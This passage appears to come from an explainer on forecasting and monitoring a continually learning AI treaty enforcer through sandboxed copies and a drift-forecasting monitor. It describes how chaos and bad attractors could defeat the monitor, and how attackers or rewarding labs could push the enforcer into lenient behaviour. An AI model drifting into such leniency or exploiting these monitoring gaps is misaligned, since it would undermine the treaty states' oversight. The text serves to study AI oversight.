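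They propose letting copies of the system learn in a sandbox, a closed environment that evaluators control, with some copies given ordinary data and others hostile data. In some runs, simulated people would react to what the system did, as laboratories would react to the enforcer. The evaluators would pause the learning at intervals to test each copy and map the range of behaviour the system could develop. They would also use the records of how the copies changed to train a monitor that forecasts how the real system will change. The treaty's staff could then learn, for example, that forty years of slightly biased ratings usually lead to fewer inspections, and intervene in the fifth year.

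Pacchiardi and colleagues describe two obstacles that could defeat the plan. The first is that learning might be chaotic, with tiny differences growing until prediction is impossible, as in weather forecasting. If a difference between two copies doubled with each update, it would grow a millionfold in about 20 updates. A monitor might then forecast the next few years well but be almost useless for predicting year 50.

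The other obstacle is that a learning system may have several attractors, which are states it tends to settle into and has trouble leaving. Every sandbox run might settle into good behaviour, while a rare series of inputs could lead the real enforcer into a bad state that no run had reached. An attacker would look for such inputs. Feedback could make the bad state harder to leave, for instance if laboratories got used to a lenient enforcer and rewarded it for staying lenient.

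Nobody knows how common either obstacle is. Pacchiardi and colleagues want evaluators to start with present-day systems, where existing tests cover only narrow tasks. Another problem with a sandbox for the enforcer is that the staff would have to invent the data. They could simulate fifty years of biased ratings fairly well, but they couldn't write the next fifty years of biology papers.

Developers could instead build systems that are easier to predict. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest limits on how much experience a system may accumulate, automatic pauses or rollbacks when forecasts become unreliable, and contractive updates, which bring different copies closer together as they learn from the same data. The toy model of growth medium orders has updates of this kind. If two copies start with ideas of normal that differ by a tonne, and both accept the same monthly reports with α at 0.1,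 the difference after 50 reports is

0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.005 tonnes,

or about five kilograms. This makes the enforcer's path easy to forecast from its data, but only because its starting point has almost stopped mattering. The treaty states want the opposite for the enforcer's values. If its grasp of the ban changed in the same way as its idea of a normal order, whoever supplied the data would eventually matter far more than the people who wrote the treaty.
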